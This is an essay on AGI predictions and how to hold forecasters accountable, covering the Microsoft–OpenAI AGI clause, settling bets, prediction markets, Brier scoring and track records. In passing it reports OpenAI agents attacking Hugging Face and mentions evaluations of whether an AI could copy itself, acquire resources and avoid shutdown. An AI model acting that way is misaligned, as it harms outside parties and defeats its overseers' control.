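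Before he founded his own AI company, xAI, in 2023, he predicted superhuman AI or AGI five to seven years ahead. Afterwards he predicted it within about two years. He may have shortened his timeline because he had a commercial interest in doing so, or because ChatGPT had appeared in the meantime and many researchers without such an interest were shortening theirs too. Five statements are too few to tell which explanation is right.

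Musk's October 2025 post is the only one of his predictions that gives a probability, and it was about Grok 5, his own company's next model. A 10% chance commits him to very little, since he can claim to have been right whether or not Grok 5 turns out to be AGI. His 2022 prediction is the most likely to reflect well on him, because he made it before he had an AI company and its deadline is still three years away.

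### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" in return. For several years, a clause between the companies meant that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI's judgement that it had done so could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause from 2019 onwards.

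Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). It therefore had a motive to announce AGI early and free itself from Microsoft, its largest investor, which reportedly worried that it would.

The definition in OpenAI's Charter was too vague to prevent this. In 2023 the companies reportedly agreed on a financial definition, according to Willison's account of documents seen by The Information. AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

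Profits are much easier to check than general intelligence, but they are a poor substitute for it. OpenAI might earn $100 billion from a chatbot that nobody would call AGI. It might also build AGI and earn much less, because several rivals had built it too and competition had driven down the price. The phrase "able to generate" also leaves the target partly vague, since a system might be able to generate the profits years before it did.

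Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that October. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would now have to verify it. Some of Microsoft's rights no longer depended on AGI at all, but others still did. OpenAI changed the terms again on 27 April 2026, in an agreement that OpenAI (2026) summarised:

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
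| OpenAI's sales through other cloud companies | Restricted until AGI | Allowed for all products |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |
| Limits on computing power if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI | Until someone declared AGI | Not mentioned |

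On 27 February, OpenAI and Microsoft both published a joint statement saying that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged. In April, both companies published terms under which the revenue payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", without mentioning AGI or the panel.

Willison and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) concluded that the clause was dead. The companies' own statements leave no real doubt that it no longer affects the payments or the exclusive licence. They have not said publicly what became of the panel or the provision on research methods. But Brockman told a reporter in September that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, and nothing either company has published contradicts him. The clause has almost certainly gone, and the panel apparently never had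 a declaration to verify.

The panel offered better protection against a false claim than most bets on AGI do. It was of little use to the public, though, because the companies didn't publish the working definition or name the experts. It could also act only after OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, so it couldn't catch a company that built AGI and didn't announce it.

OpenAI and Microsoft, which both had good lawyers and direct access to the technology, replaced "until AGI" with "through 2030" in their agreement. They had other reasons to renegotiate, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through Microsoft's competitors, but they evidently thought a date and a cap were a safer basis for dividing billions of dollars than a judgement about general intelligence. Brockman made his remark about the AGI era four months later, when such a claim could no longer cost Microsoft money.

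### Making a target accountable

OpenAI could make its 2028 target far easier to judge by publishing something like this in 2027:

> By 31 March 2028 one of our AI systems will carry out thirty research projects, each of which would take an experienced researcher about a month. An outside evaluator will draw the projects from a sealed list. Nobody will help the system after giving it the brief. Human researchers will do the same projects, and reviewers who don't know which results are whose will compare them. We will have met our target if the reviewers rate the system's work at least as highly as the human researchers' work in at least fifteen projects. We think there is a 40% chance of this. The evaluator will publish the result by 30 June 2028, whatever it is.

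The definition has to come before the result, or the company can adjust it to fit whatever it has built. Stating a probability also makes the target a forecast. The human side of the trial would take thirty months of one researcher's time, a modest expense for a company whose median researcher was using $2,400 of agents a day, at list prices, by October 2026.

Outside measurement is harder to arrange, because the evaluator needs access to unreleased models and confidential research. OpenAI has begun to allow some of this access. In November 2026 it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to study whether its models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, 2026). None of them is assigned to check the claim about the research intern, but they could do so with much the same access.

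The terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), would suit such a check quite well. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

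Companies also have to publish their failures. If ten companies each set a target with a 30% chance of success and only the successful ones reported back, the public would hear of about three targets, all met, and would trust the next one far too much. Altman's warning that OpenAI might fail was a good start, but OpenAI then announced success, so nobody has seen what it does after a miss. People who keep public records of such claims can find a missed target only if its date and wording are still available.

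A strict deadline could do harm if it tempted a company to rush. OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki has since urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily. Few people would want to hold it against OpenAI if it missed its March 2028 target because it had stopped to make its systems safer. The terms could let it postpone the trial for safety reasons if it announced the delay, the reason and a new date before the original date. Without that condition, any company running late could falsely claim a safety concern in the final week.

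## Settling claims and scoring a record

Few people who predict AGI settle their claims. When the predicted date passes, the forecaster and her critics argue about what she meant. If the terms were clear, settling the claim takes a few days' work, and the result can go on a record that shows over time how far to trust her.

### From deadline to verdict

Take the forecaster who gave a 60% chance that one AI system would do twenty office jobs by the end of 2030. In January 2031 she, her critics and their judge should take these steps:

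1. **Freeze the wording.** They publish the terms as she first posted them, with any agreed amendments and their dates.
2. **Gather the evidence.** They save copies of the employers' reviews and anything else they rely on, because web pages change.
3. **Let both sides argue.** Each side gets the same fixed period to explain how the terms apply to the evidence.
4. **Rule.** The judge answers the question in the terms, in writing, even if everyone has since become interested in a different one.
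5. **Publish.** The verdict, the reasons and the loser's objections go next to the original claim.

The wording comes first because people who have already seen the reviews will be tempted to read "median employee" in whichever way suits them.

One Manifold market, *Will LLMs be better than typical white-collar workers on all computer tasks*, followed most of these steps. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had predicted that before 2026 AI models would beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes. The market's creator promised to ask for counterexamples in January 2026 and allow 48 hours of discussion. The creator also promised not to trade, because the result depended on their own judgement. When a reader pointed out that the title seemed to ask about *some* task instead of every task, the creator corrected it. The market resolved "no" on 17 January.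 Asking for counterexamples was a good method because a single one would refute a claim about every task.

The large exchanges settle too many contracts to discuss each one at this length. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a Kalshi staff member decides whether an event meets the terms, while Polymarket's token holders vote on it and forfeit tokens if they vote for the losing side. The penalty discourages careless voting, but it also gives voters a reason to back the answer they expect to win, even if they read the terms differently.

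### Concessions and void results

A bet can be settled early if the loser concedes, as Barnett and Besiroglu did in 2023. According to Manifold, its market on Christiano and Yudkowsky's Olympiad bet was due to resolve "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. That worked because they agreed, but Yudkowsky, who stood to gain, could have triggered it alone. A safer rule would count only an acknowledgment from the person who stood to lose.

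A concession ends a bet but doesn't prove the forecast right. If someone bets against an event happening by 2030, concedes and pays in 2027, and the event never happens, the record should include both the payment and the failed forecast.

A result is void when the terms can't produce an answer, for example because a benchmark's owner has withdrawn it. The terms should list the grounds for voiding a result in advance, since whoever is losing will have a reason to look for some. Void results can also make a forecaster's record look better than it is. Suppose she makes ten predictions at 80%, of which six come true, two fail and two are void. Her success rate is 6/8, or 75%, which looks well calibrated. But if the two are void because nobody tested a machine that would obviously have failed, it is fairer to count them as failures, which lowers her rate to 60%.

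### The market that had no definition

Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* had no detailed criteria for deciding whether a system was AGI. Its rules described AGI as able to "theoretically perform any intellectual task that a human being can", and listed abilities such as learning quickly and learning from experience. The market would resolve "yes" if someone created such a system and publicly announced it before 1 January 2026. It was one of about 25 markets with the same wording, each for a different year. The creator had told a trader that no existing criteria seemed right and that they would write their own list if they didn't find a suitable one, but they deleted their account without writing it.

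In the spring of 2025, a moderator called dreev asked traders what should replace the missing definition. One candidate was a Turing test of at least two hours, with AI experts as judges and human contestants who had science doctorates. The other was the "drop-in remote worker", an idea from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In dreev's version, an AI counts as AGI if it can do everything a remote employee does, including joining video calls, sending emails and writing code, at least as well as people do.

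Traders found faults in both. An AI trained not to deceive people might fail the Turing test by admitting it was an AI. An AI might also do a remote worker's job without learning from experience, which the original rules required. That requirement was itself unclear. One trader thought it could mean that the system had to keep retraining itself, or only that it had to take extensive notes, as Anthropic's Claude was then doing while it played *Pokémon*.

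Dreev was also betting heavily on "no" and told the traders so. He expected the remote-worker standard to be harder for an AI to meet, so choosing it would help his bet. He joked that his "ironic bias" was to choose the Turing test so that nobody could accuse him of bias. A judge with money at stake can therefore err in either direction, and nobody can tell which from the disclosure.

Some traders wanted to void the whole series, according to Manifold, and one suggested bringing in moderators who held no positions. Others objected that voiding a market takes back profits people made years earlier. While they argued, two large bets on "no" each pushed the price down to 5%. When the price of the 2027 market fell too, one trader guessed that people had realised moderators would settle it, and would do so more conservatively than the creator. Another attributed the fall to fading excitement about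 new models. If the first trader was right, part of the fall reflected a change in who would settle the market rather than a change in expectations about AI.

The dispute ended in a compromise. On 2 November 2025 another moderator, Stralor, added a ruling to Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2027?* that tied it to dreev's market. If the answer in dreev's market is "no" for a given year and every earlier one, the corresponding market in the series also resolves "no". If the answer is "yes", the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty".

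The moderators' procedure is sensible for most cases, because it settles the easy ones quickly and postpones the argument until there is a machine that might qualify. But the definition in the market that now serves as the baseline, Manifold's *In what specific year will we hit AGI?*, is unfinished. The market page describes it as "a work in progress", and it leans towards the remote-worker standard. There is also a conflict of interest, because dreev trades in the market and makes the final decision on its outcome. He has promised to explain his reasoning and to hand the decision to someone else if necessary, but he would decide when that was necessary.

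The market on AGI before 2026 was trading at 1.1% around the time of the ruling, and it presumably resolved "no", as the two markets for earlier years had. Later markets in the series could be harder to settle. In February 2026 a trader posted a *Nature* article arguing that AI already had human-level intelligence, and the original wording is loose enough that somebody could demand a payout on that basis.

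Another market creator avoids defining AGI by holding a poll at the start of each year. Manifold's *What will be the first year that a poll majority says had AGI* stays open until more than half of respondents say AGI existed in the previous year. The poll will reflect whatever meaning of AGI people eventually settle on, but traders can vote for the answer that pays them.

### The Brier score

Grading a forecaster who gave a probability requires a score as well as a verdict of true or false. The most common is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all her predictions, and lower is better.

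Suppose Carol gave an event an 80% chance and Dan gave it 30%:

| | If it happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Carol (80%) | (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 | (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 |
| Dan (30%) | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 | (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09 |

The event happened, so Carol scores 0.04 and Dan scores 0.49. Dan did worse on this event than someone with no knowledge who always says 50%, since that forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

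Forecasters can't expect to improve their scores by exaggerating. If Carol believes the probability is p but announces q, her expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

She can't control the first term, and the second is zero only when she announces the probability she believes. If she believes 60%, she expects to score 0.24 by saying so and 0.40 by claiming to be certain.

But one event is weak evidence of which of them is the better forecaster. Carol had given the outcome 2.7 times as much probability as Dan (0.8 against 0.3). An onlooker who assumed that one of the two probabilities was right, and began with no reason to favor either, should now be about 73% confident that it was Carol's. If the true chance was 30%, Dan was exactly right, yet he would still score 0.49 whenever the event happened, which is three times in ten.

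### One date or many predictions

A forecast of when AGI will arrive is a single prediction, and an outsider may wait decades to score it. If a forecaster's median is 2032 and AGI arrives in 2036, that doesn't show she is badly calibrated, since she gave half of her probability to years after 2032.

Shorter-term predictions give outsiders more evidence for judging a forecaster's accuracy. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, has published ten predictions for the end of 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and she is about 80% confident in each. Five are things she expects AI to be able to do, such as organising a birthday party for 20 children or playing *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old. The other five are things she expects it won't be able to do, such as organising a wedding for 100 guests. She therefore expects about four predictions in each group to be correct.

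Five predictions are too few to judge a forecaster. If her 80% claims come true only half the time, she would still get at least four out of five right 19% of the time. With fifty predictions, she would get about 25 right on average and would almost never reach 40. This assumes that the predictions are independent, which predictions about AI seldom are. One unusually good model could make a dozen benchmark forecasts wrong on the same day, so fifty AI predictions may provide no more evidence than ten unrelated ones.

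The probabilities also have to be exact. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo gave each achievement on a list a more than 50% chance of happening by the end of 2025, including AI that could write effective multi-step plans better than any human. Getting half of the list wrong would be a respectable result if he meant 55%, but a terrible one if he meant 90%.

Even a long record of short-term predictions mostly measures skill at short-term prediction. Someone might forecast next year's test scores very well and still have no idea how many years away AGI is.

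### Four records compared

Researchers have tried several ways of grading AI forecasts, and the results are hard to compare because each record measures something different.

| Record | What it grades | Who grades it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | How fast AI moved in 2025 compared with the scenario | The scenario's own authors | About 65% of the forecast pace, later "more like 75%" |
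| AI 2025 survey, Cotra's entries | Eleven questions with one deadline | The team that ran the survey | Somewhat too high on benchmarks, much too low on revenue |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The median of an expert panel | The institute | Substantial underestimates of progress |
| Rodney Brooks | A list of dated predictions from 2018 | Brooks | Mostly right, by his own account |

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues wrote *AI 2027* as a month-by-month story with numerical predictions, so they could compare those predictions with what happened in 2025. Progress at 65% of the scenario's pace means that AI advanced in twelve months about as far as they had predicted for eight. For example, they predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the leading models scored about 75% that August.

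Kokotajlo's measure is more useful than a list of hits and misses because a reader can use it to adjust the rest of the forecast. In the scenario, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 35 months, until March 2028, and at 75% it would take 31 months, until November 2027. But this calculation assumes a steady pace, whereas the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development, and slower progress than predicted in 2025 doesn't show whether that will happen.

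The AI 2025 survey has the best design of the four for comparing people, because everyone answered the same questions and the organisers, Sage, determined the answers. It had five questions about benchmarks, four about the risk categories in OpenAI's safety framework, one about revenue and one about how much the public cared about AI. Cotra entered her forecasts on 13 December 2024.

She overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from about 2% to about 24% roughly a week after she entered her forecast. Someone who answered ten days later would have seemed more accurate without being a better forecaster, so everyone must answer on the same day for the comparison to be fair.

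Her largest error was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. She predicted $17 billion for December 2025, and Sage's figure was $30.5 billion. She thinks she started from Sage's estimate for 2024, about $4.5 billion, and multiplied it. A friend who looked into it thought $6.4 billion was more accurate. If she had applied the same multiple to that, she would have predicted about $24 billion and been 21% too low instead of 44%, so part of her apparent error may have come from Sage's 2024 estimate.

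Cotra's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026 is $110 billion. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to Reuters, and *The Business Times* put OpenAI's above $40 billion in August. Those two companies already total more than $105 billion, so her median will probably be too low again, though the result should fall well within her stated range of $60 billion to $300 billion. Her forecast for Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, is doing better. She predicted a top score of 169 by the end of the year, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 in September. Her third median, a METR time horizon of 24 hours, may have to be voided because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

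The Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Earlier forecasts it collected erred in the same direction. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave about a 2% chance to an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave about 9%. Their Brier scores are 0.96 and 0.83. A group's median doesn't show which members were right. Still, the experts' pessimism about benchmarks makes their distant dates for AGI somewhat less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that they are too pessimistic about AGI as well.

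Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published his list of predictions on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050. He predicted that many of the events on it would happen "no earlier than" a given year. For example, he said that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. Such a prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given year, and it counts as right even if the event never happens. This form suits Brooks's aim of correcting what he saw as hype, but a record of such predictions can't show whether he is too cautious until an event happens earlier than he predicted.

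### One hit in five

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed eleven public predictions about AI in its 4 September issue. Of the five that had been settled, one was a hit and four were misses, including Amodei's claim about code and one of Musk's about superhuman AI.

The Ledger logs the "loudest" AI predictions, so its hit rate of one in five doesn't show how often AI predictions in general come true. Suppose half of the public's predictions about AI come true, but a wrong prediction is four times as likely as a right one to become notorious and get into the Ledger. The Ledger's hit rate will then be 20%. Five predictions is also a very small sample. Even if the editors had picked five at random from predictions that come true half the time, they would have found one hit or none in 19% of such samples.

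The Ledger's entry for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, makes the problem worse. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". The Ledger added this claim in June 2026, five years after the deadline, when radiologists clearly still had jobs. If editors add claims whose outcomes are already known, the hit rate depends on which claims they choose.

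The Ledger also graded a different claim from the one Hinton made. It counted him right if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and wrong if the workforce kept growing. The number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, which is good evidence against his advice to stop training them. But he predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists, and testing that means comparing their diagnoses. He was very probably wrong about that by 2021 too. The entry's most prominent figure is a projection of the number of radiologists in 2055, which can't show what had happened by 2021. Two AI models checked the verdict and agreed with it, but their agreement adds little if both applied the wrong test.

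For the single hit, the Ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting the Olympiad gold medal, but he had said only that its probability was above 16%. At 16% his Brier score is 0.71, far worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. He still did better than Christiano, who said 8% and scores 0.85.

The Ledger does well to publish its grading rules, archive its sources, date every change to a verdict and leave open predictions out of the total. It would be more useful if it picked its claims before anyone knew the results, by a fixed rule such as every dated prediction that the heads of ten companies make in a year. *2025 in AI predictions* collects claims from a much wider range of people and would be a better place to start.

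A hit rate should also be judged against the difficulty of the forecasts. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* reviews the ten forecasts that an annual industry report made for the year ahead and finds about half of them right. GPT-5 Pro estimated that, on average, 3.1 of the report's next ten forecasts would come true, so getting five right again would be a good result. A forecaster who predicted only that things would stay the same could easily get nine out of ten right.

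### Grading one's own forecasts

Many forecasters grade themselves because hardly anyone else will. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus reports that sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 were correct "by my count", and he links to the full list so readers can check. If "high confidence" meant 90%, he should have expected about fifteen correct, so the result is consistent with good calibration. The result is more impressive if his opponents would have disputed many of the seventeen at the time.

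He also writes that no system solved more than four "or maybe any" of the tasks in his bet with Brundage. That leaves the count anywhere from zero to four, a wide range for measuring progress towards eight, and Marcus has a stake in the answer. A self-grader in this position could ask a known critic to grade the same list independently, then publish both sets of grades.

People who grade their own predictions especially like the verdict "directionally right", which means that things moved the way they said but not as far or as fast. The verdict is sometimes fair. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought it "very likely" that a data centre of at least one gigawatt would be fully operational before mid-2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating data centre had a capacity of about 946 megawatts. He was wrong, but only by about 5%, and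 most people had no view on when a data centre would reach that size.

Nearly any forecast of progress in AI will be directionally right, because AI keeps improving. Amodei was directionally right about code, but so was everyone who predicted a smaller increase. Scorers should therefore record a missed forecast as wrong first, and then record how far off it was, in megawatts or months, as Kokotajlo and his colleagues did with their 65%. Anyone who wants credit for the direction should also be able to name a result that would have counted as the wrong direction.

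### Forecasts that change

Good forecasters change their minds, so scoring should not penalize revisions, but it should still count the earlier forecasts. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance for nine months, raises it to 90% for the tenth, and the event happens. Her final forecast scores 0.01. Her average score over the ten months is 0.58, which better reflects how accurate her forecasts were for someone who relied on them throughout. Metaculus and similar sites keep the dates of every revision, so they can calculate both scores, but a forecaster who publishes on a blog has to leave her old forecasts visible.

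A bettor's forecast can change after the bet is made. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one of the two bettors lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to a quarter and later to about one in eight, because so many customers were paying for AI that he found it hard to imagine them all leaving, but he kept to the bet. Readers who saw only the wager would think he still expected a crash at roughly the original odds, so a public record should list his latest probability and its date next to the stake.

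## Whether bets and dated predictions improve the debate

Readers can use a scored record to judge how far to trust one forecaster. Hanson and Tabarrok made a broader claim, that betting would improve public argument as a whole. "Improve" is vague, but it could cover several changes that an outsider could observe. Forecasts might become more accurate, and opponents might be able to state their disagreements more precisely. People might change their minds more readily when evidence arrives, and voters and governments might make better decisions.

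Nobody appears to have studied whether bets on AGI improve the debate. Few such bets exist, most of the larger ones are still open, and there is no comparison group of similar people who argued without betting. The available evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, a structured discussion of AI risk, and a few public quarrels.

### When accountability helps

A bet makes people accountable for what they say. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability can reduce people's biases, have no effect on them or make them worse. It helps most when people learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cares about accuracy and whose views they don't know. If they know the audience's views, they tend to shift towards them, and if they have already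 committed themselves, they tend to look for reasons why they were right.

Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that people should not feel pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

Most public bets on AGI fail these conditions. Marcus had been criticising AI companies for years when he bet against Brundage, and both men knew roughly what their readers believed. Betting at that stage could easily make each side more defensive. Knowing what an audience believes also affects professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. When held accountable, they sometimes stressed what the people they answered to would accept rather than the most accurate information. AI executives are similarly accountable to investors, and sceptical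 columnists to subscribers.

But the participants in many of these experiments only had to justify themselves well. A bettor also has to be right, and when a bet is well drafted, the audience has little say in whether the bettor was right.

### A ten-month trial

People often demand more accountability after a conspicuous failure, such as the mistaken reports of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) warned that accountability would not solve all of the intelligence agencies' problems and called for controlled field trials before anyone imposed more of it.

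Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) reported a trial of roughly this kind in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015 within a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 1,850 participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory before 2015. The researchers randomly assigned participants to be judged on accuracy alone, on method alone, or on both equally. They scored method partly on habits such as updating often and citing sources, and partly on how useful other forecasters found the participants' explanations. They also compared these groups with people who were not held accountable for either accuracy or method.

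| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Equivalent to always giving the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 63% |
| Accuracy and method | 0.30 | 61% |
| Method | 0.33 | 59% |
| Nothing | 0.41 | 55% |

The researchers added the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so these Brier scores run from 0 to 2, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.5. The last column gives the constant probability on a yes-or-no question that would produce each score.

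The bottom row overstates the benefit of accountability because the people in it were not well matched with the others and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since training made no significant difference in a separate comparison among accountable forecasters, but the lack of feedback may have mattered a good deal.

The difference between people judged on accuracy and people judged on method is firmer evidence, because the researchers assigned those groups at random. It was also a surprise, because earlier laboratory work had mostly favoured judging people on their method, as Patil, Vieider and Tetlock describe in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*. In the tournament, the advantage of judging people on accuracy grew over the months. Chang and colleagues had expected it to grow, because people judged only on results can experiment and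 keep whatever works.

That explanation depends on frequent results. The forecasters who were held accountable for accuracy received a new score about three times a month. Questions in such tournaments ran from a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*. Someone who bets that AGI will arrive by 2035 gets one score, years later, and can't use it to improve that forecast. The trial is therefore much stronger evidence for a steady series of short-term predictions, like Cotra's ten for 2026, than for a single wager on AGI.

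It also found that forecasters who were held accountable for their method gave explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. A bet rewards being right but not explaining why, so a debate that relied on bets alone might produce better forecasters whose reasoning nobody else could use.

### Whether the money matters

Marcus and Brundage have $22,000 at stake in their bet, whereas Christiano and Yudkowsky staked only their credibility. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) examined whether betting real money makes predictions more accurate. It compared TradeSports, where traders used real money, with NewsFutures, where they used play money, during the 2003–04 American football season.

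The play-money market predicted the games as well as the real-money market. Siemroth recounts that the researchers entered each market's prices in a forecasting contest, and the two markets finished sixth and eighth out of almost 2,000 entrants.

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues suspected that two effects had cancelled out. Real money gives traders a stronger reason to look for information. But play-money traders can become rich only by having been right before, so the largest play-money bets come from people with good records. On a real-money exchange, anyone with savings can place a large bet.

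Neither effect works the same way for AGI. A football trader can build a record within a season, but nobody has a record of predicting when AGI arrives. The neglected prices in the Manifold market on deBoer's seventeen conditions also suggest that play money motivates traders only weakly over long periods. Still, the football result makes it doubtful that a $20,000 stake produces a better forecast than a $20 one. A larger stake may persuade an opponent to read the terms carefully, but the study did not test that.

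### Twenty-two people look for their disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports the closest thing to an experiment on the AGI debate, though it involved no bets. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. Half were worried specialists in AI or related risks, and the rest were sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The institute called the project an adversarial collaboration because the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed.

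After weeks of discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe had fallen from about 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from about 0.1% to 0.12%. The worried group still thought catastrophe more than 160 times as likely as the sceptics did. The institute concluded that neither side had moved substantially towards the other, and it found little sign that the participants had failed to engage or had misunderstood each other.

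The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether an evaluator such as METR would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap by about one percentage point. Most of the disagreement about 2100 did not come from different expectations for the next few years.

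This makes it much harder to settle the argument with short-term bets. Two people who share nearly every forecast for 2030 have little to bet on, even if they differ enormously about what happens afterwards. The sample was small, though, and the organisers chose people with strong views. People with more moderate views might learn more from the same questions.

The project did much better at clarifying the disagreement. The organisers also asked about a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, including a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the worried group 40%. A bet on 2100 would have shown only that the groups disagreed. The broader question showed that both had a fairly grim view of the distant future and disagreed mostly about how soon the worst could happen and how bad it would be.

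### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Stated odds can add to an ordinary conversation, as a podcast of 27 November 2026 shows. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had discussed when AI would transform the world in a dialogue three years earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Erdil's timeline was then about three times as long as Cotra's, which was about three times as long as Kokotajlo's. Erdil's was therefore about nine times as long as Kokotajlo's.

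Their main disagreement in 2026 was over a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that years of progress happen in months without extra computing hardware. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years and said Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. Kokotajlo expected rapid acceleration once AI research was fully automated, and he thought full automation was slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

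Before betting on these numbers, the two men would have to agree on the event and the deadline. Patel's written summary describes the event as AI that is more competent than any human expert "before 2029", and gives Erdil's probability as around 20%. Three years from the recording would end in November 2029, almost a year later, and a machine could surpass every expert without a software-only singularity.

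The conversation cleared up one misunderstanding that odds alone would not have. Patel introduced Kokotajlo as believing that AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that he did not think it likely that everyone would be dead by then. He expected humans to lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially, a condition that a bet on extinction by 2029 would not have included.

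Patel had expected a debate, but the two agreed on more than he had thought. Both said that even the lower probability was high enough for society to need a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it would later want a treaty. People with such different odds can agree on a precaution if its cost is low enough. If a precaution costs a tenth as much as the harm it would prevent if the singularity came, it is worth taking for anyone who gives the singularity more than a 10% chance, so someone at 20% and someone at 50% should both want it. If it costs a third as much as the harm, the threshold is 33%, and only Kokotajlo should want it.

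That is roughly where they disagreed. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, while Kokotajlo wants companies to slow down a great deal. Clear odds showed which policies depended on the disagreement, so they were useful even without anyone winning a bet.

Even a result would favour one man only weakly, as with Carol and Dan's forecasts. If Erdil gave an event a 20% chance, the other man gave it 50%, and it didn't happen by the deadline, an onlooker who had trusted them equally would be only 62% confident in Erdil's figure (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5)).

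### Whether people change their minds

*Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) argues that competitions between rival camps put pressure on the losers to admit mistakes. It also describes how losers avoid admitting them, by claiming that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. The pressure builds if they keep losing in later rounds, but a bet on AGI usually has only one round, and "it will happen eventually" is an especially easy defence for someone whose date has passed.

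Some forecasters who bet have since changed their views, which is encouraging. Barnett publicly shortened his timelines while he still had money at risk. Erdil, in an earlier interview with Patel, joined Besiroglu in defending the view that AGI would take another three decades, but by November 2026 his median date for full automation was 2040. Full automation is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, so this looks like a real change. But betting may not have caused it, since AI had improved a great deal in the meantime and many people who had never bet on AI also shortened their timelines.

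Critics can also hold people to their past statements without a bet, as Scott Alexander tried to do with the psychologist Steven Pinker in 2026. Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker declined, saying that live debates are confrontational and bad for finding the truth, and replied with an open letter that made four arguments. Alexander responded with his own letter, which compared Pinker's remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 with what later models could do.

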